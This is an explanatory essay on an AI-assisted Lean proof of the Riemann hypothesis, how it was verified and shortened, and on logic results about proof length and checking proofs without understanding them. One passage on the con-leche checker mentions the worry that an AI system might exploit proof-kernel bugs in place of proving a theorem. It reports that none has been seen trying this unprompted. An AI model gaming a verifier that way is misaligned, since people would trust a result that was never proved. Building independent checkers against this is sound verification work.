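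Tao ranked the announcements of 20 November from most to least "digested". He put the Euler proof first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper came second, since its strategy is broadly clear but it still needs a proper, professionally written proof. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code, came last.

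## Is the Riemann hypothesis settled if nobody yet understands its proof?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Within a day, other people had run it through several proof-checking programs, and few specialists now seem to doubt that the hypothesis is true. But nobody, including Alpöge, claims to understand the whole proof.

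### Primes and zeros

Prime numbers thin out as we count upwards, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and his formula predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the error in this estimate can get.

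In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

We can also write it as a product, with one bracket for each prime:

ζ(s) = (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/5ˢ + 1/25ˢ + …) × …

If we multiply out the brackets, the term 1/nˢ appears exactly once for every whole number n, because n has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 1/12ˢ comes from 1/4ˢ in the first bracket and 1/3ˢ in the second. This is how a sum over all whole numbers contains information about primes.

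Riemann allowed s to be a complex number a + bi. The sum has a finite value only when a, the real part, is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line.

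Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in Gauss's estimate. When we count primes up to x, the wave from a zero with real part β has height x to the power β, if we ignore some less important factors. At a million, a zero on the line gives a height of 1,000, and one with real part 7/8, the limit OpenAI claimed in October, would give about 178,000. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side of it, so the error is smallest if there are none. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the error at a million is below 550.

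The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which compares primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, with those that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11. Below 100 there are 11 of the first kind and 13 of the second. The generalised hypothesis implies that the two counts stay close.

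### Why people wanted a proof

Over several decades, mathematicians have written hundreds of papers that assume the hypothesis is true and work out what follows. A proof turns many of those conditional results into theorems. Number theorists have already begun to rely on this proof. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), from the same month, cites Alpöge's Lean release and the computer logs that show it passing its checks.

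But they hoped a proof would also bring new ideas. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Tao saying in March that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found, to solve them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections are only partly known. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports his comparison with the Rosetta Stone. A checker can certify the conditional theorems without anyone understanding the proof, but completing Pasten's dictionary would require people to understand it.

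### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the archive is seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained comments. There was no written proof. In a footnote, he said that he had amused himself by generating one and "hit 250,000+ pages". Several newspapers reported that figure as the proof's length. Alpöge later said the number was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and described the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

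In August Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeros, a by-product of asking Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. According to a timeline in Alpöge's note, the work that led to the proof began on 6 October and ended late on a Sunday night in mid-November. The release came in the week Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible", said there had been "a constraint to respect", and denied the obvious cynical explanation.

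Alpöge's account of who did what is the only one there is. He says he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the later argument uses automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) on groups of high rank, a subject Alpöge admits he has little mastery of. He writes that he released the proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

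Even the timeline came from Claude. Alpöge warns that on points where Claude is the expert, his note paraphrases a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". So the note is good evidence of what he thinks he contributed, but weaker evidence of how the proof works.

### Checking 17 million lines

An early Hindustan Times report, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, said that reviewers still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checks could take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

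They could do this quickly because the formal statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they and others added the zeta function and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. Alpöge proved this statement, so nobody had to trust a version that he or Claude had written. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, although Lean has to assign it a value, as it does for 1/0. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean reads 1/2 as a half and does not round it down to 0.

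A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these proofs check the definition about as well as possible.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof itself on the day it came out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, since a change to a definition there could have altered the meaning of the theorem. He then had the proof exported as plain data, about 62 gigabytes of it, for other checkers to read. By that evening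 four of them had accepted it:

| Checker | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Lean's developers | accepted every file |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro and others, in Lean | accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | accepted the full export in just over three minutes |

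Two of the checkers that come with Lean had refused the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. The limitation was in the checkers, not the proof, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it. According to the communities' statement, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's, as Buzzard's third test requires.

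The official certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's main file contains five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each checked all five. Rubinstein also scanned the source files for hidden assumptions and published an explanation of why the statements correctly express the intended theorems. His results are in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorems do not cover the wider families of L-functions that some other conditional results need.

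Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks. Claude's repeated involvement is a reasonable cause for concern, but a limited one, because Lean's kernel and nanoda have other authors and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun them. People have also run the proof through checkers written in C# and Java.

Con-leche also has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the official kernel has checked this proof, and the remaining risk is mostly in the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on. Breitner built con-leche after the summer's kernel bugs led people to worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says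 he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unprompted.

James Maynard told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the result was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hales's referees were about as certain of his proof of the Kepler conjecture after reading it for several years. Maynard's verdict took hours and did not depend on anyone having read the proof.

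### How the argument seems to work

The proof developed from a theorem about a simpler problem. The equation y² = x³ − x has 7 solutions modulo 5, where only remainders on division by 5 matter. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for any prime p, the number of solutions modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 4.5 when p = 5. This bound is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for this curve, and it contains the same square root.

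In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such bounds. He constructed a nonzero polynomial that vanishes several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 1)² vanishes twice at x = 1, because both it and its derivative are zero there. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes M times at each solution, there are at most D/M solutions.

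Whole numbers have no derivatives, so there is no obvious way to say that one "vanishes M times", but divisibility can do a similar job. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 20 × 19 × … × 11 divided by 10 × 9 × … × 1, which is 184,756. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 divide the first product, and nothing in the second can cancel them, so they must all divide 184,756. Their product, 46,189, therefore cannot be larger than 184,756, which limits how many primes there can be between 10 and 20. Pafnuty Chebyshev proved estimates of this kind in the 1850s. For large numbers, this version of the argument overestimates the logarithm of the product of the primes by up to 39 per cent. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, an argument of this kind would need an error in that logarithm no larger than about the square root of the numbers involved.

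According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the proof centres on this kind of tension, between objects with very high divisibility and a limit on their size. The objects come from theta functions, which are rapidly converging sums such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, and from elliptic curves with an extra symmetry called complex multiplication. The curve y² = x³ − x has this symmetry. If (x, y) is a solution, so is (−x, iy), because the substitution changes the sign of both sides.

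Alpöge's timeline includes one of the ingredients. On such a curve, the a-th derivative of a certain theta function, suitably scaled, is divisible by roughly p to the power a/p for about half of all primes p. With a = 1,000 and p = 7, that is about 7 to the power 140. Taking logarithms and adding up over the primes gives a weighted sum over primes that is at most the logarithm of the derivative's size.

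One of the sums in the timeline gives each power of a prime p the weight log p and adds up log p × (X/n − 1) for all the prime powers n up to X. At X = 10 the total is 9.11. The formula for its expected value is

X log X − (1 + γ)X

where γ is about 0.577, and this gives 7.25. If the total never exceeded the expected value by much more than √X, the Riemann hypothesis would follow. An upper bound is enough because a zero off the line would add a wave that rises as far as it falls, and would eventually break through any such ceiling.

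The hard part was making the bound sharp enough. To do this, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another on a different group. They chained the lifts together, and in Alpöge's account each one imitates one more order of vanishing in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested that for a sum up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, an idea Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts.

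Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, is still a long way from a proof. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two estimates that he derives from published theorems. He does not prove the main inequality but reduces it to thirteen further statements in classical language, for which the reader still has to rely on Lean. Someone who works through the guide can therefore see how the main inequality is used, but not yet why it is true.

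### Shorter versions and first explanations

People who analysed the original code found that only 6.6 per cent of it is the final argument, and that the rest builds tools, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. The analysts tried to delete everything the theorems did not use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent of the code, and the result never compiled.

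On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version about 99.6 per cent shorter, again with Claude writing all the code. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified that, and then folded it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, which accepted it after five hours. The five theorems are word for word the same as before. Sernau stressed that no mathematician had yet read the proof through. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that even a short computer proof differs from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

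Still, if the short version proves the same theorems in only 76,000 lines, most of the original's 17 million reflected how Claude had worked and not how hard the mathematics is. Alpöge had expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

There are also two long accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems wrote much of both, and no independent person has yet reviewed either in full. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz posted a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", which draws on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) calls it the accessible account everyone was waiting for. A six-page note can set out the logic of a proof but must take most of the hard steps from elsewhere, and it is too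 early to know whether specialists will learn the argument from this one.

The clearest progress is on the simpler setting. In a footnote, Alpöge's note sketches a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne that greatly generalises the one about counting solutions modulo p. In outline, the argument takes a quantity M that is at least 0 and shows that M plus an error R equals something that is at most 0, so M is at most the size of R, which is about a square root. An AI-written expansion of the footnote appeared online, and Zhang (2026), in *On an elementary proof of Weil II*, rewrote it because he found it poorly polished. He treated only the simplest case, which he thinks contains the heart of the argument, and left the other cases to readers. The theorem already had three proofs, so the new one wasn't needed to establish it, but it is short enough for people to learn and contains one of the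 two ideas from which Alpöge started.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to Dedekind zeta functions, the counterparts of Riemann's function for larger number systems such as the numbers a + b√2. The extension is less secure than the original result because its Lean code assumes three outside theorems as extra axioms, and people still have to check that the axioms state those theorems correctly.

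By early December, nobody had substantiated a serious error in Alpöge's proof, but a claim to have debunked it spread widely online. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) examines how so many people came to repeat that claim.

### Should he have released it?

An author usually vouches for a proof and answers questions about it, but this hasn't worked for Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture or for Alpöge's proof. Mochizuki says that he understands his proof, but most specialists don't believe it. Alpöge's proof is believed by most specialists, but he says that he doesn't yet understand all of it. He can answer questions about the original idea, but for much of the later argument he would have to study the Lean code like everyone else.

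When Alpöge released the code, he left much of the explaining to other people. Rubinstein had 164 pages of notes ready the next day, and Sutherland and many others spent their own time checking the proof. Some of them no doubt enjoyed the work, but an author would normally have done it before publishing. Alpöge defends his decision by saying the alternatives were worse. He thought it inappropriate to attach a huge, unreadable machine-written document to this problem, and he says he could not have lived with waiting any longer. He has promised to study the argument, speak about it and write it up.

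The case for releasing the proof is fairly strong. Anyone could check it immediately, and within two weeks outsiders had learned more about its structure than Alpöge had explained in his note. If he had kept it private until he understood it, others might have spent months on a problem that was already solved. But the same reasoning would excuse releasing almost any certified proof, and few problems are famous enough that strangers will work out an explanation.

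Maynard said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He said no human yet fully understood the proof.

### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different attempt at the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo called "The Music of the Primes". Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had begun looking for a proof almost twelve years earlier, in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they had planned to work on it for another year before announcing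 it.

Conrad told The Washington Post that Alpöge's news had left them with a hard choice. Normally Masullo would have had time to correct mistakes before anyone else saw the draft, but Conrad feared that if they kept quiet, people would come to believe that human creativity requires AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* includes his comments and reports that, about eight hours later, Vakil added to his post that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy was sound.

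The manuscript is also unfinished. Masullo derives a formula that connects the positions of the zeros to arithmetic data, and he sketches in his introduction how the hypothesis should follow. But on page 522 he leaves himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that by Masullo's own account the draft is far from ready.

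Masullo's draft is an unfinished attempt to prove something broader than Alpöge's theorems, since it covers Hecke L-functions, a family that includes the Dirichlet ones. If his strategy works, mathematicians will gain a stronger theorem and a proof whose author can explain why he took each step. Before 20 November, the main reason to spend months reading such a manuscript was to find out whether the hypothesis was true. Readers now have to be interested in the ideas or the broader theorem, and it is not clear how many will be. The AI models that found problems in the draft may also help repair it, although the proof would then no longer be entirely human.

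### The prize

Like the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. The institute requires general acceptance by mathematicians, as well as publication and the two-year wait. On the day of the announcement, the institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the news "an announcement of historic significance". He told the BBC that the institute had written its rules "in a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the million dollars.

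None of those conditions requires anyone to understand the proof. In practice the publication requirement comes close to doing so, because a journal referee would need a written article rather than an archive of Lean code. General acceptance may be easier to meet, since most of the people who checked the code already regard the theorem as proved. The two-year wait cannot begin until Alpöge or somebody else publishes a written proof, and by early December nobody had.

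## Are there proofs that no human could ever follow?

Anthropic's staff shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 99.6 per cent within five days, so the original was far longer than it had to be. But logicians have known since the 1930s that, in any formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, some theorems have only enormous proofs. Many of these proofs are too long for any computer to write, so machines cannot follow them either. Whether there are proofs that machines can follow and people cannot depends on what human minds can learn, and philosophers disagree about that.

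### Why some theorems have only enormous proofs

Peccatte (1998), in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, quotes a short argument that the mathematician Joel Spencer published in 1983. Measure statements and proofs by the number of symbols in them. Suppose that a program could calculate, for every length n, a number F(n) such that each theorem with n symbols has a proof of at most F(n) symbols. We could then find out whether any statement S is a theorem:

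1. Count the symbols in S to get n, and calculate F(n).
2. List every text of at most F(n) symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 100 texts of length 1, 10,000 of length 2, and so on, so the list is finite.
3. Check each text to see whether it is a proof of S.
4. If one of them is, S is a theorem. If none is, S is not a theorem, because a theorem of that length would have a proof on the list.

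Step 3 is always possible because, as the logician Pudlak points out, any formal notion of proof must let a computer check efficiently whether a text proves a given statement. The procedure might run for longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end with the right answer.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which statements are theorems. Turing's argument is about whether programs ever stop. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so H is impossible. If we could always tell which statements are theorems, we could build H by checking whether "this program stops on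 this input" is a theorem. When a program stops, the record of its run is a proof that it stops, and when it doesn't, a reliable system contains no such proof. So a procedure that always identifies theorems cannot exist either.

For any computable function of a theorem's length, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the function's value. Spencer's example was 10¹⁰⁰ × 2^(2ⁿ), where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. If such a theorem had only ten symbols, its proof would need more than 10⁴⁰⁸ symbols. He warned that calling these theorems short is slightly misleading, because the argument does not show how large n has to be.

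For any n, there is a limit to how long the shortest proof of an n-symbol theorem can be, because there are only finitely many such theorems. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, constructs a bound from the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. No program can calculate such a bound, so we cannot use it to decide when to stop looking for a proof.

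We can write down a theorem with an enormous proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Consider this statement:

*This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

For any chosen length, there is a statement that is true exactly when it has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than that length. If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove this by checking the proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the statement and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no proof that short. It does have a longer proof, which checks every text below the chosen length and shows that none of them proves the statement.

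The previous paragraph is a short proof of the statement. It assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, and this assumption shortens the proof by a googolplex symbols. Nobody has any other use for the theorem, which fits Calude and Staiger's warning in *Long and short proofs* that a theorem with a long proof may be unimportant or even trivial.

### Boolos's curious inference

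In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a more general result about stronger systems. First-order arithmetic can make statements about all numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also make statements about all properties of numbers, third-order arithmetic about all properties of those properties, and so on. According to Gödel's speed-up theorem, each system proves infinitely many of the previous system's theorems in far fewer steps, and no computable function limits the saving. For example, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length l in the stronger system but no proof of 2ˡ steps or fewer in the weaker one. Gödel wrote that moving up one level makes it possible "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available". He never published a proof, according to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021). Others proved a version that counts symbols, and Buss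 proved the version that counts steps in 1994.

The logician George Boolos made the speed-up vivid in "A Curious Inference" (1987). In ordinary notation, his five premises and conclusion are:

```
(1) f(n, 1) = 2
(2) f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
(3) f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
(4) 1 has the property D
(5) if x has D, then x + 1 has D
Therefore f(5, 5) has D
```

The function f grows very quickly:

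| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| n = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| n = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The direct proof of the conclusion starts with 1, uses premise 5 to show that 2 has D, then that 3 does, and so on up to f(5, 5), which is far larger than anything in the table. Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, the last entry in the table. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, give a larger figure, about f(5, 5) steps, for systems in which a proof cannot establish a lemma and then reuse it, which is roughly how most automatic theorem provers work.

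The second-order proof fits on a page. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, explains its main idea, which is to define the collection of things we can reach by counting up from 1:

1. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Let N contain everything that has all the inductive properties. Then 1 is in N, and x + 1 is in N whenever x is, so 5 is in N.
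2. In row 1 of the table, f(1, 1) = 2 is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, x) + 2, which is f(1, x + 1). Being an x for which f(1, x) is in N is therefore an inductive property, so every x in N has it.
3. Suppose f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. In the next row, f(n + 1, 1) = 2 is in N. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, so is f(n, f(n + 1, x)), which is f(n + 1, x + 1). The next row therefore stays in N too.
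4. So every row that we can reach by counting from 1 stays in N, including row 5, and f(5, 5) is in N.
5. Premises 4 and 5 make D an inductive property. Everything in N has it, including f(5, 5).

Ketland wrote the proof as fourteen lemmas, which the proof assistant Isabelle verified quickly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automatic provers that can handle second-order reasoning. None could solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied the difficult part, one or two definitions such as "inductive", several provers found a short proof, including the necessary lemmas. These provers work very differently from language models, so the experiment does not show whether an AI system could have come up with the definitions.

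### What new concepts do to the length of a proof

Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives everyday examples. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Most people see this at once, and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two pigeons) proves it in a few lines. To say that there are 100 people in first-order logic without numbers, we need 100 variables and a clause saying that they all differ. Ketland estimated that a proof in this logic would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Even the statement that a library has a million books would be about ten kilometres long in print.

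A SAT solver produced the 200-terabyte certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem. Most SAT solvers are based on a method called resolution, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Stephen Cook had already found much shorter proofs by allowing new variables that stand for combinations of old ones. Each new variable is a definition. The Pythagorean triples certificate may therefore be so long partly because the solver lacked a useful concept, although nobody knows of one that would shorten it.

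So we cannot tell from the length of a proof in one system whether people can understand why the theorem is true. People readily see that Boolos's inference is valid, so he concluded that their thinking cannot resemble a standard first-order derivation.

Shorter proofs do depend on accepting stronger concepts, and some people doubt much weaker ones. *What Evidence is There That 2^65536 is a Natural Number?* (Isles, 1992) argues that the usual proof by induction that every power of a whole number is a whole number may be subtly circular. Few mathematicians share this doubt, but someone who did would have even less reason to accept the step from premise 5 to f(5, 5).

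### Do natural theorems behave like this?

Boolos designed his inference to need a long proof. The logician Harvey Friedman has looked for examples closer to ordinary mathematics, starting from a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1960. The theorem is about trees, which are sets of points branching out from a single root, as in a chart of one person's descendants. Each point has a label from 1 to k. One tree fits inside another if we can match its points with points in the other that have the same labels, so that branches that split at a point in the first tree also split at the matching point in the second. Kruskal proved that in any infinite sequence of such trees, some tree fits inside a later one.

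In Friedman's finite version, the first tree has at most one point, the second at most two, and so on. The claim is that for any number of labels k, there is a length n at which some tree must fit inside a later one. With one label, n is 2, because the single point of the first tree fits inside any second tree. With two labels, the first three trees can be one point labelled 1, two points labelled 2, and one point labelled 2. Any fourth tree has a point labelled 1 or 2, so the first or third tree fits inside it and n is 4. For larger k, n soon becomes unimaginably large.

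Friedman's *length of proofs* (1998) considers the claim that such an n exists for six labels. A computer could in principle verify it by trying every possible sequence, but n is far too large. The paper reports that any proof of it in a certain strong system has at least as many symbols as an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. But Kruskal's theorem gives a short proof. If no n worked, there would be sequences of every length without a fit. Since there are only finitely many trees of each size, we could use these sequences to build an infinite one without a fit, which Kruskal's theorem rules out.

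The proof of Kruskal's theorem needs impredicative definitions, which define something by referring to a collection that contains it. Boolos's N is an example, because being in N is one of the inductive properties that define N. Mathematicians use such definitions routinely.

Kruskal's theorem is natural, but its special case for six labels is interesting mainly because its proofs are long. Friedman said his highest priority was making his examples more natural. He was also confident that some simple statements have short proofs from very strong axioms about infinity but only enormous proofs from ordinary set theory, though as of 1998 he had not yet worked out an example.

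Spencer asked whether short, interesting theorems always have short proofs, and in 1983 he gave two apparent counterexamples, the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Their proofs are long, but nobody has shown that they have to be. A known proof sets an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, while a lower limit requires an argument like Boolos's. No theorem that mathematicians wanted for its own sake has been shown to need a proof too long for a human to follow when all the usual methods are allowed.

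Gödel saw that limiting a proof's length changes the problem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², people could leave yes-or-no questions to the machine. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Computer scientists now recognise this as a form of the unsolved question of whether P equals NP. Buss argues that no practical method exists, partly because finding mathematical truths is hard even for people and machines working together. The results of 2026 make that reason a little weaker, but finding some proofs is very different from reliably finding every short one. Without such a method, nobody can show by search that a theorem has no proof a person could read.

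### Reading 17 million lines

According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says his proof would be far too long for anyone to check if it were printed out. Someone who read one line of Lean a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 120,000 lines a year, though that pace is probably optimistic for difficult passages.

| Version of the proof | Lines | Reading time |
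|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 17 million | 142 years |
| Shortened version, readable edition | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Shortened version, compact edition | 76,000 | under 8 months |

At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years to read the original. That fits into a career, but the reader would have forgotten most of it by the end. A hundred people could divide up the reading, much as group theorists divided up the classification of finite simple groups, and finish in less than a year and a half at a line a minute each.

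All three versions prove the same theorems, so these times measure the text and not the idea. Rubinstein found that the theorems in the original version depend on 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations. But a reader who understood the proof would remember a few goals and the reasons for pursuing them, rather than every item, and could work out many of the details again.

Shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. If the argument contains a few difficult ideas, someone might spend a year on 50 lines and skim the next 50,000. The reading time is a sensible estimate of the work of checking every line by eye, but nobody has to do that now that several kernels have checked the code.

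### Checking without learning anything

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why or anything else. A well-known example, by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, uses the three-colouring of graphs.

Anna wants to convince Ben that she can colour a certain graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. She secretly shuffles the colours, so that all the red vertices might become blue, and puts each vertex's colour in a locked box. Ben picks an edge and Anna opens the two boxes at its ends. If the colours differ, she shuffles again and they repeat the test.

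If Anna has no valid colouring, at least one edge will reveal this when Ben picks it. In a graph with 100 edges, he has at least a 1 per cent chance of picking such an edge in each round. The chance that she goes undetected for 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 500 million. But in each round Ben sees only two different colours chosen at random, which he could have chosen himself, so he learns nothing about how to colour the graph.

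This also works for theorems. Given a theorem, a program can build a graph that can be coloured in this way exactly when the theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols. A mathematician could therefore convince everyone that she had proved a conjecture without revealing any of the ideas in her proof. When computers carry out the protocol, cryptography replaces the boxes, so the protocol's guarantees hold only if nobody can break the code.

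A checker can also avoid reading most of a proof. Checking a few random lines of an ordinary proof is a poor test, because one bad line among 17 million can ruin it. According to the PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, we can rewrite any formal proof in a somewhat longer form that a checker can test by reading a few symbols at random. This form is called a probabilistically checkable proof, and the number of symbols read stays the same however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and a purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. After 30 independent tests, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than one in a billion.

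The rewriting spreads every mistake across the whole text. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than ten points, because their difference has at most ten roots. Suppose we store information as such a polynomial and write out its values at 1,000 points. Changing the information means changing at least 990 of the values, so a checker who looks at just one will probably notice. The real construction is much more complicated, since it must also test whether the values come from a polynomial.

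These methods don't help with Boolos's direct derivation, because somebody has to write the whole proof before anyone can sample it. But if a machine can write a proof, people can become almost certain that the theorem is true, even if they could never follow the argument. A limit on human understanding would therefore not limit which theorems people can know to be true.

### Are some concepts closed to human minds?

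In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that a kind of mind can be *cognitively closed* to something, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. A monkey, for example, will never learn what an electron is. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to how the brain produces consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we may be able to solve, from mysteries, which our minds are not equipped to solve. He has pointed out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. In his view, the inborn structure that lets us learn some things easily must also prevent us from learning others.

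Neither of them was writing mainly about proofs, but their view would imply that some theorems have manageable proofs only in terms of concepts that people cannot acquire, though a machine might. If a machine wrote such a proof, we could check it but never understand it.

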